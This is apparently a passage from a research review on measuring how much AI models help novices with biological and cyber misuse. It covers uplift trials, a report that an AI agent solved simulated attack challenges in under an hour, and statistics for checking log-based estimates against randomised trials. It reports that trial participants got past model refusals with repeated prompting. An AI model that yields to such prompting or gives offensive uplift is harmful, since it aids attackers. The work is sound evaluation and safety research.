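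Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked through the six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between the two conditions from task to task, in an order the researchers set by rule rather than at random. Another 47 people, with STEM backgrounds and programming experience, did the two sets of long coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this group to one condition, and most did a single task.

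Alternating participants between conditions cancels out stable differences in ability, but the questions may still be harder in one condition, and people may carry over what they learned with AI to a task without it. The larger limitation is that six of the eight sets depended on the same ten people. Even with dozens of answers from each, a sample of ten provides little information about how much uplift varies among novices in general. Most of the ten were also staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention that this gave them less reason to cheat, but it also gave them less reason to spend hours on a hard question without AI.

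AI failed to help on only one set, a long virology exercise where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Everyone doing that exercise had been given the scientific paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to contribute because participants only had to read the paper rather than search the literature. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, and it would have been smaller if the comparison group had had better sources.

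Novices using AI often scored lower than the AI did alone. On a molecular biology test, they averaged 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%.

### Attacks on practice computers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a similar trial in cybersecurity from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills, who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

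Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The estimates of uplift for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. With so few participants, even an 18-point gain could fail to reach significance. If half the participants were novices, for example, with about 39 in each arm, the 95% interval around that gain could extend up to 22 points either way. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be even less certain.

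Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This fits the laboratory trial, where AI also helped more people to begin tasks than to finish them. Aguirre and colleagues also found signs of faster work. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither result was significant, and both exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, for instance, their slow times would make AI look less useful.

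In the NeuroGrid hacking competition, 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. This comparison is observational because the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that can set up an AI agent for a competition may well be better at hacking to begin with. The RAND trial can't be used to estimate how much of the 27-point gap this explains, because its participants used chatbots rather than agents and attempted different challenges.

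Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from RAND's trial to an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. With simple prompts and very little human help, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. People in the trial had failed at the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot.

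The researchers operated the agent themselves, so this was not an uplift trial. But in the original trial, success without AI was close to zero on the harder challenges. If novices can install Claude Code and enter similar prompts, as Sperisen and colleagues expect, their uplift on those challenges must now be very large. Whether this extends to real targets remains uncertain, because the practice systems had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond.

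Other measurements also show rapid progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research firm Lyptus Research that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Length here means how long a task takes a human expert. If that pace continued, task length increased about sevenfold between August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and December 2026. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents kept improving, with no plateau, as they received more computing power for a task. Uplift measured with 2025 chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how much agents help now.

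### Trials run by AI companies

AI companies can test a model before release and without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The indicator lists no trials for the other six companies it covers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. However, Hong and colleagues cite a human study that OpenAI published in 2024.

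According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models showed notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes those safeguards as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic STEM backgrounds. Trials this small can support such a decision without providing a precise estimate. For example, if plans were scored out of 100 and scores within each of two groups of ten had a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval for the difference between the group means would extend about 19 points either way.

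Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April 2026, describes two later trials in biology. One asked participants to write a virology protocol, and the other concerned a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card, describes the participants in Anthropic's uplift trials as PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. These trials therefore measured uplift for much more skilled people than the novices in the independent studies.

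In the virology trial, people with Mythos Preview scored higher than people without AI. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, reports that their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This difference reflects progress between models, not uplift over using the internet without AI. In the other trial, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. Judging whether the model uplifted a plan requires imagining what its author would have written without AI.

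By June 2026, Anthropic believed that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold for novel weapons, but this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the equivalent judgement about the next version depended mostly on weaknesses that red-teamers observed while probing it for dangerous abilities. Red-teaming can reveal what a model does badly, but estimating uplift also requires a comparison group that works without the model.

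### Why the results differ

The three largest independent studies used models of roughly the same generation, but they measured different things.

| | Participants | Time allowed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 156 hours | Success at three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices in two groups | Up to 13 hours per task | Accuracy on written and coding tasks | About 17% with AI, 5% without |
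| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | 8 hours | Completion of the easiest simulated attack | 18 points higher with AI for novices, 5 for technical people |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. The computer-based study's odds ratio of 4.16 looks far larger than the 1.8 for cell culture in the laboratory trial, but the absolute gains are similar, at about 12 and 14 percentage points. Scale doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since some of the written tests showed gains of more than 20 points and the laboratory trial's primary outcome showed none.

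Another reason is that laboratory participants have to carry out the model's answer by hand, while participants in a written test can just submit it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes the same distinction between cybersecurity, where a model can act directly on a computer system, and biology, where causing harm requires someone to get materials and work through the constraints of a laboratory. Yet in the laboratory, AI helped most with cell culture, a hands-on task, and least with cloning, which depended heavily on choosing the right DNA fragments, so the results don't follow a simple division between knowledge and manual skill. The models' accuracy on each task seems to have mattered as well.

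The time limit alone can change a trial's result. In the laboratory trial, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, so an earlier deadline might have widened the gap in success rates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a ten-person pilot in which the gap narrowed with a second attempt. After one attempt, three of the five people with AI had finished all the steps, compared with one of the five without. After two, four people with AI and three without had finished. A misuse trial with a short deadline may therefore measure speed more than ability, which would overstate uplift for an attacker who can take months.

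Participants also differed in how well they could use AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience in testing models or writing prompts. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them diagnose problems. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI became less confident in AI between the second and eighth weeks. Safeguards also differed between trials. The laboratory trial ran with the classifiers removed, and about 90% of participants with AI in the computer-based study showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. In the RAND trial, half the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three more prompts to get past them. The RAND estimates are therefore closer to the uplift from public models than to the uplift the same models could provide without restrictions.

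### Description or statistical power

Some researchers think small uplift trials should not aim for statistical power at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues this from experience with its pilot, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Four people in the AI group finished, compared with three in the other group. This difference alone is no evidence of an effect from AI. If the same seven people would have finished with or without AI, a random division into two groups of five would put at least four of them in the AI group half the time.

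The Los Alamos researchers conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed description of where people get stuck, what mistakes they make and how they react when the AI is wrong. For example, they observed that an earlier, multimodal version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggests both a limit on uplift and a place where safeguards might work, neither of which a success rate would have revealed.

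The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lends some support to this position. The researchers ran pilots and a careful power calculation but still overestimated the success rate without AI by a factor of nearly three. Many of the trial's most useful findings came from its records of intermediate steps and conversations.

Random assignment and a larger sample can deal with variation between people, so that variation is not a reason to abandon testing. The Los Alamos researchers also propose a rule for sample size that shows why it is difficult to do without a comparison. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest about 100 people in the AI group to catch successful uplift that happens 1% of the time. With 100 people and a 1% chance each, there is only a 63% chance of seeing any success. One success also would not show that AI had caused it, since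 the same person might have succeeded without AI.

Their advice to choose tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI helps statistical power. If none of 76 people succeeded without AI, five successes among 77 people with it would be enough for significance in the test that Hong and colleagues used. The laboratory trial had nearly that many successes in its AI arm, but five people in the other arm also succeeded.

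METR's case for large, rigorous trials answers Los Alamos, although it wasn't written as a reply. The laboratory trial's result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates. The trial also established how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds an uplift of 15 points, researchers will have a baseline for interpreting it. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with several models in each, and perhaps recruiting continuously as new models are released. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model to an existing trial is cheap. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

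The Los Alamos researchers and METR agree more than their slogans suggest, since both would use trials to inform other tests. The Los Alamos researchers want one or more large trials to identify where uplift occurs, so that others can build cheaper tests for new models. METR would use trials to validate the benchmarks that companies run between trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two developments that would help with either plan: shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that track versions.

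However, a description can't replace a comparison between randomly assigned groups as a check on an observational estimate. Notes on where people got stuck can still help explain why the trial and the records disagree.

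## How a trial rejects an estimate, and what the rejection shows

In the running example, the uplift estimated from usage records was 40 percentage points, but the true uplift was 10. Suppose researchers who know only the estimate check it with a trial of 150 people, about the size of the laboratory and cybersecurity trials.

### The test, step by step

Before the trial, the researchers fix the estimate they are testing, the margin of error they will tolerate and the significance level. In the simplest case, the margin is the same for everyone, such as 5 points. In the formal version by Fawkes and colleagues, it can vary with recorded characteristics, so researchers could tolerate less error for novices than for experts.

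The researchers then make the two figures comparable by using the same outcome and the same mix of people for both. If four-fifths of the trial's participants are undergraduates, the researchers average the estimates from the records, giving the one for undergraduates a weight of four-fifths and the one for everyone else a weight of one-fifth.

The trial has 75 people in each arm and success rates of 45% and 35%, so the estimated uplift is 10 points. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate typically varies by chance, is about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 26 points.

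Finally, the researchers compare the gap between the two estimates with the gap that chance could produce. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, use the statistic

T = (observational estimate − trial estimate) / √(s²_obs + s²_trial)

where s_obs and s_trial are the two standard errors. At the 5% level, the test rejects the observational estimate if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The example's 1,000 records have a standard error of 2.8 points, so T is 30 divided by 8.4, or about 3.6. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 trials. The margin doesn't rescue the records either, because even 35 is three standard errors from the trial's 10.

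A million records would raise T only to 3.8, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the trial. The trial also limits what the test can detect. The trial cannot distinguish an uplift of 10 points from 0 or 20, each only 1.3 standard errors away. By Hussain and colleagues' power formula, the test (without a margin) has a 94% chance of detecting a 30-point error in the records, 66% for 20 points and 22% for 10. The chance reaches 80% at an error of about 24 points.

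### Disagreement within groups

A test of the average can miss errors that cancel out. If records overstated uplift by 20 points for students and understated it by 20 for professionals, their average would still match that of a trial with equal numbers of each. Hussain and colleagues therefore compare the estimates within groups chosen in advance. Because each added comparison raises the chance of a false alarm, they use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This makes a small trial much less sensitive. If the 150 participants fell into four equal groups, an error confined to one group would have to be about 56 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

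Their method can also test several observational estimates at once. Their motivating example is a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A trial had covered relapsed patients, but analyses of one observational dataset gave conflicting results for newly diagnosed patients. The method discards each estimate that disagrees with the trial where the two overlap. For patients outside the trial, it then reports a range that contains the confidence intervals of all the remaining estimates, because some of these may still be wrong. The range is reliable only if at least one of the original estimates is right for every group. That would be a strong assumption for uplift, because every available analysis of the logs might be biased in the same direction.

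*Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* presents a method that doesn't require the analyst to choose groups. In simplified form, the method gives each trial participant a score equal to twice her outcome if she had AI, and minus twice her outcome if she did not. One person's score is very noisy, but if participants had an even chance of getting AI, the average score among similar people equals their average uplift. The analyst subtracts each participant's score from the uplift that the records estimate for someone with the same characteristics. If the estimates from the records are right, these differences average zero for every kind of person.

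The test multiplies the differences for every pair of people, giving more weight to pairs with similar characteristics. When the differences are noise, positive and negative products cancel. When the records overstate uplift for one kind of person, people of that kind tend to have differences of the same sign, and the products add up. The same calculation yields a "witness function", which shows where the records and the trial differ most and in which direction. It might show that they give similar estimates for biology students but not for programmers.

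The researchers tried this on the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy in both a randomised trial and an observational study. To bias the observational data, they removed some of the untreated women who had stayed healthy. When they removed each such woman with a probability of 5%, the new test rejected the observational data in 67% of resampled datasets, compared with 58% for a test of the average and 40% for a test of groups chosen in advance. Testing groups chosen without knowing where the bias lies can therefore detect bias less often than testing the average. However, the trials in the researchers' simulations had 2,955 participants, about 19 times as many as the laboratory trial. With 150 people, searching across many characteristics would detect only large disagreements.

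### From disagreement to a lower bound

A rejection doesn't show how strong the hidden confounding is. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses a trial to calculate the least confounding that could explain the disagreement. It measures confounding by Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which unrecorded characteristics raise or lower a person's odds of receiving the treatment. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the running example, the odds of using AI are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for trained people and 1 to 4 for untrained people, so the true Γ is 4.

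For any assumed Γ, the records imply a range of possible uplifts. If Γ is 1, the uplift must be 40 points. If Γ is 1.5, it could be anywhere from 25 to 50 points, and if Γ is 3, anywhere from 0 to 60. Researchers raise Γ from 1 until the range overlaps the trial's interval. The interval's upper end is 26 points, so the two first overlap when Γ is about 1.5. The researchers can then say with 95% confidence that the strength of hidden confounding is at least 1.5, but they can't use the trial to set an upper limit.

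The true value of 4 is much higher than the bound, and even a trial with unlimited participants would raise the bound only to about 2.3. This is because the method has to allow for the worst case, in which the hidden characteristic completely determines who succeeds. Training has a weaker effect, raising success without AI from 10% to 60%, so it takes more confounding to produce the same error. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also found in simulations that the bound was loose unless the hidden characteristic was closely related to the outcome.

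De Bartolomeis and colleagues also applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative, where the observational data had suggested that hormone therapy protected women against coronary heart disease and the trial indicated the opposite. They compared their lower bound on confounding with a critical value, the smallest Γ at which the records no longer show whether the treatment helps or harms. For all the women, the bound was 1.224 and the critical value 1.164, so there was enough confounding to overturn the observational conclusion. Among women who had not used the therapy before, the bound was 1.009, below the critical value of 1.017. A test for any confounding would have rejected both datasets.

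In the running example the critical value is 3, so a bound of 1.5 would not trigger a warning. No warning is needed about the direction of the effect, because AI does help, but the records still overstate the uplift fourfold. Misuse researchers would do better to base the critical value on the size of uplift that would change their decision about safeguards.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's first developer trial produced the best-known rejection in uplift research, though it rejected people's beliefs rather than an estimate from logs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided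 whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked with Cursor, an AI code editor, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Expert economists had predicted a 39% saving, and expert machine learning researchers 38%.

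The evidence against the developers' belief is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the public data using an interval designed for small numbers of participants. It runs from 0.2% shorter to 41.6% longer, so it just includes no effect. The 20% saving the developers believed in is still far outside it, about five standard errors from the trial's estimate. Their belief is contradicted whether the change is measured per task or in total hours. The 19% is the typical proportional increase per task, while Lijo puts the increase in total hours at 24%, or 34% without adjusting for the fact that tasks in the AI condition happened to be harder.

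However, the trial rejected an estimate of the average effect. Because the developers did each task in only one condition, Lijo can say only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how AI changed those times, so it is risky to validate a transcript-based estimate against users' own sense of the time they saved. Becker and colleagues did not test any estimates from logs, so their result doesn't show that those are wrong by a similar amount. It also concerns tools from early 2025, which current coding agents have far surpassed.

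### Forecasts and the choice of scale

The laboratory trial's result can also be compared with two sets of predictions. The first is the assumptions that Hong and colleagues used to choose their sample size. The second is the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected from 77 people before the result was known. These people were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

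| | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | | | −10 to 7 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The interval for the difference excludes all four predicted gains, though it only narrowly excludes the one the superforecasters predicted. The interval for the ratio excludes none of them, so the trial rejects the predictions only if the effect is measured as a difference.

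The results differ between the ratio and difference scales because almost everyone overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. A forecaster who thought AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 could be right about the ratio but wrong about the difference because the tasks were harder than she expected. If the true success rate without AI were 4%, that ratio would mean a gain of 5 percentage points, which the trial does not exclude.

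Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the result. Hong and colleagues specified the difference in proportions as their primary estimand, although their headline result is a ratio. The difference is more useful for estimating how many additional people would succeed. But when the success rate without AI varies between settings, a nonzero uplift cannot be constant on both scales. A trial of very hard tasks may reject a 15-point gain that AI would produce on easier ones.

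The planning assumptions also covered each task separately, so each can be tested against the results. Hong and colleagues had assumed gains of 5 points in cell culture, 27 in molecular cloning and 21 in virus production. The observed differences were about 14, −3 and 6 points, respectively. With a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, the trial rejects the assumptions for cloning and virus production but not for cell culture. The average gain alone would not have shown that AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, where the planners had expected it to help least.

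Forecasts are easier to test than estimates from logs. The forecasters were predicting this particular trial, so nobody had to assume that its participants resembled some other population. But the comparison treats the group's median forecasts as if one person had made them, and the median predicted gain may differ from the difference between the two median forecasts.

Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of overall risk only modestly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

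### What a rejection refutes

When a trial contradicts an estimate from logs, confounding is only one possible explanation. The test comparing the two assumes that the logs have no hidden confounding, that the trial is sound, that both figures estimate the same quantity, and that people with the same recorded characteristics would gain equally inside and outside the trial (transportability). If all four assumptions hold, the figures should differ only by chance. A rejection shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

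Suppose, in the running example, that AI users are no better trained than non-users and would also succeed 20% of the time without AI. They gain the full 40 points because they have had months of unrecorded practice with it. The trial's volunteers have had little practice and gain only 10 points. The test would give the same T of 3.6, but here the 40-point estimate would be correct for the people in the records. Researchers who replaced the 40 with 10 would seriously underestimate how much AI helps practised users.

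*Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* argues that a failure of transportability is still worth finding. If people with similar recorded characteristics gain very different amounts in the trial and the observational study, the observational estimate may not apply to future patients either. Hussain and colleagues (2022) treat this possibility as a weakness of their method, because the method could discard an estimate that is correct for people outside the trial. For misuse, this weakness seems the more serious concern. Researchers can't recruit attackers, so they would be using observational records precisely to learn about people who differ from the trial's volunteers.

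Researchers can check some explanations before doing any statistics, by comparing the tasks, outcomes and models. A difference in the mix of tasks alone can make two correct estimates disagree. Researchers can also record a suspected confounder and reanalyse the data. They resolved the disagreement over hormone therapy this way, by identifying the time since a woman had started treatment as the missing factor. The witness function can suggest where to look, but a disagreement concentrated among programmers, for instance, could reflect either confounding or unusually large gains from practice.

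Checking the trial also takes work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the surprising slowdown they measured, including flaws in the experiment. In 54 screen recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, they found three cases of cheating, too few to explain the result. They could not rule out that developers who relied heavily on AI had been less likely to take part. This became a much larger problem in METR's next trial.

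### When the trial may be the biased party

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Taken at face value, the result for new developers would reject a log-based estimate that AI saved such developers 25% of their time.

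METR warns against taking the result at face value. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

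Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 70% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven, an average of 24.5%. If she withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, even a perfectly randomised trial will find a saving of only 5%. That figure would be accurate for the tasks she submitted but far too low for her work as a whole. The trial would then reject an accurate estimate from her logs because of how its tasks were selected.

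Other problems affected the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was not allowed, and one finished none. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks the estimates are likely lower bounds on the true speedup, and only very weak evidence of its size.

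*Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (Demirel, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) extends tests for disagreement between a trial and observational records to studies where some people stop before reaching the outcome. The method works if, among people with the same recorded characteristics and treatment, stopping is unrelated to how long they would have taken. It can also work if stopping depends on that time in the same way in the trial and the records. Neither condition holds when developers give up on long tasks because a trial forbids AI, since their stopping depends on how long the task would take and ordinary work has no such rule.

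METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

The laboratory trial used fixed tasks, so participants could not withhold the ones where AI would help most. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions stayed in the results and counted as failures. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. But the trial excluded anyone who refused random assignment. As working with AI becomes normal, the people who depend on it most, and may gain most from it, will be the least willing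 to risk eight weeks without it.

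## Why a trial cannot validate an estimate for every kind of user

Suppose a set of records puts uplift at 10 percentage points for every kind of user, and a flawless trial of 150 people also finds an average of 10. This agreement does not show that the records are free of unmeasured confounding, although Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, recommend roughly that inference. Their test compares the average effect in the records with the average effect in a trial, resampling both datasets many times to see how large a gap chance could produce. If the gap is not significant, they consider it reasonable to assume no unmeasured confounding and to estimate both average and conditional effects from the records.

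That conclusion is not safe, because a trial this small can easily miss a 10-point error in the average, and errors for different kinds of user may cancel out in that average. A larger trial with comparisons within groups of users would reduce both problems. But Fawkes and colleagues proved in a 2025 AISTATS paper that no trial, however large, can confirm an estimate for every kind of user unless the researcher assumes something about how the estimate's error varies between users.

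### What the theorem states

The researcher starts with a fixed estimate ω(x) and chooses two functions, l(x) and u(x), as the lower and upper limits on the error she will accept. In the terms of Fawkes and colleagues, these functions control the correction function if

l(x) ≤ Δ(x) ≤ u(x) for almost every x

"Almost every" allows exceptions only if they make up a zero share of the population. With a margin of 5 points for everyone, l(x) is −5 and u(x) is 5. An estimate of 10 points then meets the standard if the true uplift is between 5 and 15 points for every kind of user.

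To validate the estimate, an equivalence test must therefore reject the hypothesis that Δ(x) is outside the limits for some share of users, however small. Regulators use the same logic for generic drugs. The manufacturer must provide evidence that the generic works almost as well as the branded drug, and a trial too small to provide it is not grounds for approval.

The theorem concerns the level and power of equivalence tests. Call a full description of who the users are, and how they would do with and without AI, a world. For a test to have level α, its chance of rejecting a true hypothesis must be at most α in every world. Fawkes and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 then holds for any limits, any number of participants and any equivalence test of level α:

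chance of validating the estimate ≤ α, in every world where the estimate is within the limits

At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher has at most a 5% chance of confirming that her estimate is right for every kind of user, even when it is exactly right for all of them. She could do as well by ignoring the trial and declaring the estimate valid at random 5% of the time.

The proof requires error limits narrow enough that some possible uplift would fall outside them. Uplift in success rates must lie between −100 and +100 percentage points, so even without a trial, any estimate in that range is within 200 points of the true uplift.

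### The sliver of users

The theorem follows from comparing two worlds. In world A, uplift is 10 points for everyone, as the records indicate. World B is the same except that a small group of users, a share w of the population, gains 60 points. This group might be everyone with between 2.31 and 2.32 years of experience. The estimate of 10 points is right for everyone in A but wrong for this group in B, so a test of level α can validate it in B with probability at most α.

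Each participant has a chance w of belonging to the sliver. The chance that a trial of n people includes anyone from it is therefore at most nw. When the trial includes nobody from the sliver, its data follow the same pattern in both worlds, and the test cannot distinguish them. Hence

chance of validating in A ≤ chance of validating in B + nw ≤ α + nw

With 150 participants and a 5% level, the chance of validating the estimate in world A is at most 6.5% if the subgroup is 1 user in 10,000, and at most 5.015% if it is one in a million. That chance is the same whichever world B we compare world A with, so all of these limits apply to it. Since the subgroup's share of users, w, can be as small as we like, the chance is at most 5%.

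A larger trial is likely to include someone from some small groups of users, but not from all of them. With 15,000 participants, it would probably include someone from a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 users, so a group of that size no longer gives a useful ceiling. For a group that makes up one in a billion, the ceiling is again 5.0015%.

Fawkes and colleagues use a slightly different construction. They add a small share of new people to the population, all with a very narrow range of characteristics and the largest uplift the outcome scale allows. For instance, the new people might make up 0.1% of the population and come from a range that previously contained one person in a million. The new people would then outnumber the original people in that range by about 1,000 to 1, so the conditional effect there would become almost as large as it can be, while the population as a whole would hardly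 change. They measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between two worlds in the probability of any event, which approaches zero as the share of new people shrinks.

A small trial can miss an effect on a group as large as 1% of users. Suppose the records show no uplift, which is right for 99% of users, but the other 1% gain 50 points. A 150-person trial has a 22% chance of including nobody from that group and only a 28% chance of including at least one member in each arm, the minimum for comparing them with one another. The group raises the average effect by half a point, while the trial's standard error is about 8 points. With success rates like those in the running example, detecting half a point with 80% power would take roughly 300,000 people.

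If the researcher suspected a particular group of this size, she could recruit from it directly. But she would have to know which group to suspect, and however many groups she checked, they would contain smaller ones she had not checked.

### Which errors a falsification test misses

In the same two worlds, a falsification test at the 5% level rejects the estimate at most 5% of the time in world A, where it is right, and so at most 5% + nw of the time in world B, where it is wrong. For every falsification test, then, there are wrong estimates that it rejects hardly more often than right ones (Fawkes and colleagues, Corollary 3.5). A non-significant result in a test like the one by Liu and Xie therefore cannot support a claim about every kind of user, however many people took part.

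A trial can still show that an estimate is badly wrong, because the small changes in uplift that would make a correct estimate wrong are not enough to correct a large error. Suppose the records show an uplift of 40 points for everyone and the true uplift is 10. For the estimate to be within 5 points of the truth, everyone's true uplift would have to be at least 25 points higher, and a trial can detect a difference of that size.

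Fawkes and colleagues make this precise in Proposition 3.6, using a 1955 theorem by Kraft that Bertanha and Moreira (2016) restate in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*. A test can do better than chance only if there is some distance between the worlds it should reject and all mixtures of the worlds it should not. Mixtures matter because a test that rarely rejects in each of several worlds also rarely rejects when one of those worlds is drawn at random. Fawkes and colleagues construct a world at a total variation distance of at least β from every mixture of worlds where the estimate is acceptable, so some test of level α has power of at least α + β in that world. Their world is extreme, since everyone in it gets the best possible result with AI and the worst possible result without it, but one such case is enough to show that falsification is possible.

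### No upper limit on confounding

The method by De Bartolomeis and colleagues gives a lower bound on Γ, the strength of hidden confounding. A trial cannot provide an informative upper bound, which would be more useful because it would limit how much the true uplift could differ from the estimate based on the records.

To prove this, Fawkes and colleagues describe confounding with a single parameter. At its lowest value, the limits l(x) and u(x) are both zero. As the parameter increases, the limits widen steadily until they allow the largest possible error. The strength of confounding is the lowest value at which the limits contain Δ(x) for almost every x. By their Theorem 3.8, if a 95% confidence interval for this strength is valid in every world, its upper end is the parameter's maximum value at least 95% of the time.

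As before, every world has a near copy in which a few users have the largest possible error, which puts the strength of confounding at its maximum. In that copy, a valid interval must include the maximum in at least 95% of trials. Trial data from the two worlds are almost always the same, so the interval must include the maximum about as often in the original world, even if that world has no confounding.

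This undermines De Bartolomeis and colleagues' suggestion that epidemiologists can continue their analysis if they detect only a small amount of confounding. The method gives only a lower bound on the strength of confounding. Among the women new to hormone therapy, for instance, that bound was below the critical value, but the true strength could still have been well above it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that their conclusions agree with established epidemiological knowledge, which is a good reason to believe them, but that support comes from outside the method.

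### Earlier impossibility results

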